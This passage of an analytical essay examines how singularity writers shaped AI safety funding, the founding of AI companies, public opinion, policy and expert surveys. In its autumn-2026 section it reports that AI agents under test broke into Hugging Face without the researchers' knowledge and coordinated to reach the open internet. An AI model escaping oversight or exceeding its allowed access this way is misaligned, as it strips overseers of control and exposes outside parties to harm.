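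AI safety grants remain tiny beside spending on AI itself. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025. That is roughly 720 times what safety funders gave, and the 2026 figures give a ratio of about 390 to one. The true ratios are lower, because not all of the companies' spending is on AI and the grants leave out safety research that companies and governments pay for themselves. Climate philanthropy is a closer comparison. Coefficient Giving estimates that donors gave $9–15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, at least fifteen times what AI safety received in 2025.

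Critics who describe a small, well-funded group can point to how few people supply the money. Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the 2025 total, mostly from one couple. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Until then, the fund had depended on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Some singularity writers now help decide who gets grants. Manifund lists Yudkowsky, his co-author Nate Soares and Scott Alexander among the fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to give about $45 million in its first round. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute when he wrote *AI Risk & Opportunity*, works at Coefficient Giving and jointly recommended one of its largest recent grants.

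Little of this money pays anyone to forecast a singularity, though. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might disobey, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three years, through the grant that Muehlhauser helped to recommend. Epoch produced some of the estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, that are used as evidence about explosions. Similar work by groups with other backers would be more persuasive, although funding from a worried donor doesn't make Epoch's estimates wrong.

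The sums may soon grow much larger. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets could become available, enough for $37–100 billion in donations a year. The estimate covers all causes, and how much would go to AI safety is unknown.

### Links to the founding of AI companies

Demis Hassabis's biographer says in Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that DeepMind's scientific founders, Hassabis and Shane Legg, met at a lecture on AI safety. They started the company in 2010, when few investors were interested in AI. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, whose firm invested £1.4 million and became DeepMind's first major backer.

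Such stories tend to become exaggerated. In the comment thread *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn himself corrects the story, pointing out that he took no part in the first funding round and that his fund ended up with about 1% of the company.

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He helped to start OpenAI later that year. The post recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject, and described recursive self-improvement as "a powerful force" that made it hard to say whether such machines were ten or a hundred years away. Altman also acknowledged that most people in the field felt the machines were "still many, many years away", so he knew that he was siding with a minority of researchers.

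Later accounts agree about the motive but differ over what prompted it. Altman has said Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. Musk, another founder, traced the company to a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", apparently for siding with humans over machines. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk said this in April 2026 while suing OpenAI for abandoning its original purpose, which gave him an interest in stressing the role of safety in that purpose. The 2015 post is better evidence than either recollection because Altman wrote it before there was anything to defend.

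Anthropic's link is less direct. Mallaby describes the company as a splinter group of people who thought OpenAI was not safe enough. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, and the writers' ideas stayed common among OpenAI's staff. The Decoder reports that Thiel warned Altman in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff". Thiel was complaining, so "half" is not a measurement of how many employees held these views.

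These records show that singularity writers introduced founders to investors and gave them a reason to start their companies. They don't show that the companies needed this help to exist. Hassabis and Legg already wanted to build general AI, and another investor might have come forward a year or two later. The writers' influence led to the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted, and by March 2023 he was calling for a complete halt to the development of powerful AI.

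### Books, a scenario and the autumn of 2026

Yudkowsky made that call in an opinion article for TIME, and a reporter raised it at a White House briefing. He had started the year by appearing on a cryptocurrency podcast. He told TIME he had expected "to be a tiny voice shouting into the void", but he found that people listened. He later recorded a podcast with Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman, and gave a TED talk. All of this happened within a year of ChatGPT's release, after Yudkowsky had been issuing warnings for more than two decades.

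*AI 2027* drew almost a million visitors to its website in its first weeks in the spring of 2025, by its creators' count, though that figure doesn't show how many people read it. Vice President J. D. Vance said in an interview that May that he had read it, but Business Today counts him among the opponents of an AI slowdown. That September, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title summarizes its argument, and it became a bestseller. But according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek in September 2026, the "doomers" appeared to have been losing the argument for most of the previous two years, while attention went to AI's economic promise and economic dangers.

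In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a test, its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. Hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to get access to the open internet. Other companies soon reported similar incidents. In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused his former employers of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10%.

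On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI development to slow down. Altman and Musk endorsed it, and Business Today reports that some investors sold their shares in response. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026), a report on a conference of AI researchers, executives and activists, describes the Hugging Face break-in as a turning point that alarmed people inside AI companies and reached people far outside them.

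Some of the vocabulary has also spread. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Altman as saying in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He can't have meant a point beyond which nobody can foresee anything, since OpenAI was still making plans. At least two company heads, Altman and Hassabis, are no longer much embarrassed to use the word.

In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) includes the poll. The result is weak evidence of how many people expect an intelligence explosion, because someone who gives AI a 2% chance of ending humanity could reasonably be "somewhat concerned". It is also hard to attribute the concern to any writer, because the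 news had been full of AI break-ins for six weeks.

Concern doesn't necessarily lead to action, either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Drawing on message tests with 1,063 people, they argue that harms closer to home, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raise public concern more. Their paper came out in November 2025, before the incidents of 2026 gave people a concrete example.

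### How a survey median changes in the retelling

In November 2026, Aaron Scher of MIRI told viewers of a politics programme on TVW, Washington State's public-affairs broadcaster, that the median view among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts was something like "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if people keep building it.

In the October 2023 survey, the question about humans failing to control AI had a median answer of 10%, and the other three had medians of 5%. Scher may have had that question in mind, but he gave its figure as the general view. He also changed the outcome to everyone dying. The questions covered a lasting loss of human power as well, which a respondent could fear without expecting extinction.

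A different survey suggests how much the second change matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, as Insider.gr reports, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of the world's population. Superforecasters said 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. Killing everyone would also count as such a catastrophe, so anyone answering consistently must give human extinction from AI no higher a chance than they gave the catastrophe.

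Scher's number had a source, and nearly half of the respondents to the main extinction question answered 10% or more. But his figure was twice the usual median and described a worse outcome than that median does, and a listener would not have learned from him that the surveys disagree.

Journalists make similar mistakes. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* says researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would do every *job* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In AI Impacts' survey, that date was for every *task*, and the date for occupations was 2116.

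### Self-improvement in official texts

The same article reports that the American government's National Security Memorandum on AI and the European Union's AI Act both raise concerns about AI that develops new AI. President Biden issued the memorandum in October 2024. The Act's preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models among several possible dangers. Neither text contains a forecast of an intelligence explosion, but they show that by 2024 officials in Washington and Brussels thought AI developing new AI was plausible enough to mention.

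Companies had been more explicit. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, the 2023 document it used to decide how to handle its own models, described a system that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements", and warned that the resulting burst of progress could be too fast for people to react to. Good made the same argument in 1965.

Superintelligence has also entered strategic planning, though so far mostly in think tanks. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarises a RAND paper on how the United States could keep an advantage on "an uncertain path to superintelligence". RAND often advises the American government but does not speak for it. The paper compares seven strategies, including developing superintelligence jointly with China, halting development worldwide, and building settlements where some people could survive if everything else failed. It recommends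 keeping options open because nobody knows how near the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, or whether countries can restrain one another.

Clark thinks American policy is closest to the strategy RAND calls acceleration. He co-founded Anthropic and favours more safety measures, but President Trump's decisions support his reading. TVW reports that Trump has signed executive orders to limit regulation by the states and has chosen a voluntary scheme in which intelligence agencies examine new models before release. Trump rejected the September calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

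The US government did give AI some attention that autumn. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* collects news reports of a White House summit at which AI companies promised to police themselves, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR's testimony to the Senate on 30 September about AI agent incidents. None of these is a binding rule on self-improving AI. The promises are voluntary, the inquiry concerns risks to consumers, and the testimony was about break-ins that had already happened. Britain has put some public effort into the technical problem through its AI Security Institute, which runs a pooled research fund of over £27 million, but the fund's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

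The singularity writers' influence therefore looks large if one counts official mentions and small if one counts American laws that constrain AI companies.

### The critics' case

In 2023 the Washington Post described extinction from AI as a hypothetical risk drawn from thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture". Several scholars have since tried to explain how ideas from the fringe reached governments.

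Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an epistemic culture, meaning a community with its own ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They trace its growth to online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Donors can fund each of these, and none requires the approval of established academics. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, credits this culture with driving much of today's research and policymaking.

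Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They argue that the pursuit of AGI grew out of a group of related ideologies, including belief in the singularity and effective altruism, which wealthy people in the technology industry adopted and paid to spread. In their view, people who promise paradise and people who warn of extinction are less opposed than they appear, because both treat the arrival of godlike machines as the central question of our time. The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI supports part of this account. However, the account doesn't show that the forecasts are false, since people can hold a correct belief for ideological reasons.

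O'Donovan and colleagues focus on "discursive power", the ability to shape a debate. They argue that the press amplifies a few technology leaders and prominent scientists while ordinary researchers go unheard, and that this may alienate the public. Part of their evidence is their survey, in which few researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. They also cite a prediction from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology will be more uncertain about it than people one step removed, and they advise scepticism toward anyone with a political or financial stake.

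The advice is sound, but the prediction fits the singularity debate poorly. Among the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, those at companies were closest to the technology but less divided than the academics. Both sides also have financial stakes. Jensen Huang, who dismisses estimates of extinction risk, sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of a second $25 million donation to a political fund for the AI industry, according to a New York Times report that Shapira lists. One such donation is nearly as much as Macroscopic, the fourth-largest safety funder of 2025, gave that year.

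### Replies to the critics

One reply to the critics is that these ideas predate the funding. Turing said in 1951 that he expected machines to take control, and Tech Policy Press notes that Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of control systems, warned in 1960 that machines might dominate people. No foundation paid either of them to say so. But the critics are asking why the idea spread when it did, and an idea can exist for decades before it spreads.

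*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Washington Post and to a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", argues instead that the greater a possible harm, the less evidence is needed to justify investigating it. A danger can therefore deserve attention even if only a minority of experts believe in it, and it would be reasonable for the idea to have influence beyond its scientific standing. But anyone can invent a sufficiently terrible story, so the rule also needs a minimum of plausibility. The surveys arguably show that extinction from AI meets that minimum, because the typical respondent gives it a probability of a few per cent, although they don't show that a forecast of a particular year does.

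Defenders also point to eminent researchers who changed their minds. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell had secure careers in mainstream AI and little to gain from taking a position that invited ridicule. Their support is evidence against a purely financial explanation, but citing only converts leaves out researchers who were not persuaded, such as LeCun, who has a comparable record and shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

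Defenders of these writers seldom raise the problem of the writers' own exaggeration. Mallaby takes the dangers seriously and wants more research on them, but he calls Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom "just ridiculously high". He compares it to the way foreign-aid campaigners he once observed overstated the problem and then understated how hard it would be for governments to solve. If he is right, Yudkowsky's prominence may have drawn attention away from the more moderate claims of most worried researchers.

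*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the common charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. One version holds that such talk increases hype and investment. A critic must then show that hype and investment rose, that talk of extinction caused the rise, and that the rise drew effort away from present harms. The last step may fail even if the first two hold, since rules against present harms can also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The second step looked plausible when DeepMind and OpenAI were starting out. In September 2026, such talk apparently had the opposite effect, when company heads called for a slowdown and share prices fell.

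### Experiments on crowding out

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about the harms AI is causing today. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. All three ran in the United States, and the second also ran in Britain.

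In each experiment, all participants except a control group saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about catastrophic dangers, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

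| Effect of reading about catastrophic dangers | First result | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 (first experiment) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (second experiment), not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
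| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (second experiment), borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

Only one number in the last three rows is clearly negative, a drop of 0.42, whereas all three rows should have been if talk of extinction crowded out other worries. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they needed the correction because, with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if nothing had any effect. The drop narrowly missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051), so it was a warning sign, but it did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger, with 4,800 people. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophes.

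The experiments are good evidence of what people think shortly after reading a few headlines, but they can't show the effect of years of hearing about extinction. More importantly, a person can rate two dangers highly at once, whereas a foundation that spends $10 million on one can't spend that money on the other. A Senate committee that holds a hearing on superintelligence likewise has less time for facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes this point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave well-documented harms less visible.

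The funding records don't show whether money for AI safety has displaced money for other causes. Coefficient Giving says it is also greatly increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare in 2026, so its AI safety money has not obviously come out of its other causes. Nobody appears to have compiled yearly totals of grants for work on bias, privacy and other present harms of AI, so it is unclear whether those grants grew or shrank as safety funding rose.

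### Which came first

If money and publicity persuaded researchers, their opinions should have changed after the money arrived and roughly in step with it. If researchers' opinions attracted the money, the opinions should have changed first. The table compares the dates, using the AI Impacts surveys to measure opinion.

| Year | Money and companies | Even odds of human-level AI | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
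|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind starts; Thiel soon invests | | |
| 2015 | Musk gives $10 million; OpenAI starts | | |
| 2016 | | 2061 | 5% |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives OpenAI $30 million | | |
| 2022 | | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving commits $168 million | 2042 | |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving commits $351 million | | |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving expects over $1 billion | | |

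The writers influenced investors and founders well before most researchers came closer to their views. In 2009 the AAAI's panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, and within a year Thiel was meeting Hassabis. The critics are right that a few rich people in this period acted on forecasts that the field's leaders doubted.

This funding did little to change researchers' forecasts. Donors built up a field of AI safety research between 2016 and 2022, but the date by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance barely moved. It shifted substantially only after ChatGPT's release. No grant programme changed that abruptly, so the new AI systems are the likelier cause. Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change.

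The large increases in funding came later. Coefficient Giving says it is spending more partly because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did, as one would expect if funding followed expert opinion. But it was already convinced of this prospect, and it also cites AI companies' revenue growth, its staff's own use of AI and possible new donors. The jump in safety papers at leading conferences between 2023 and 2024 also came after ChatGPT. Grants probably did more to increase the number of papers than to change opinion, because the people who write them need salaries, but most of the newer papers come from outside the dedicated safety organisations.

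Press attention followed events even more closely, rising in 2023 after ChatGPT and again in 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in. In between, Coefficient Giving doubled its spending while a Bloomberg journalist thought the pessimists were losing the argument. This is one journalist's impression and not a count of articles, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that more funding brings more press attention.

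The "events" in this comparison were not independent of the writers, because OpenAI built both ChatGPT and the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and Altman says Yudkowsky was critical to OpenAI's founding. The writers may therefore have changed researchers' minds mainly by helping to bring about these systems rather than through their arguments. The order of events cannot show whether somebody else would otherwise have built the same systems at about the same time.

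The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its experts about AI catastrophes in May and June 2026, just before the Hugging Face disclosure. If it surveys the same people again, the change in their answers will show how much that summer's events shifted expert opinion, which comparing yearly totals cannot show.
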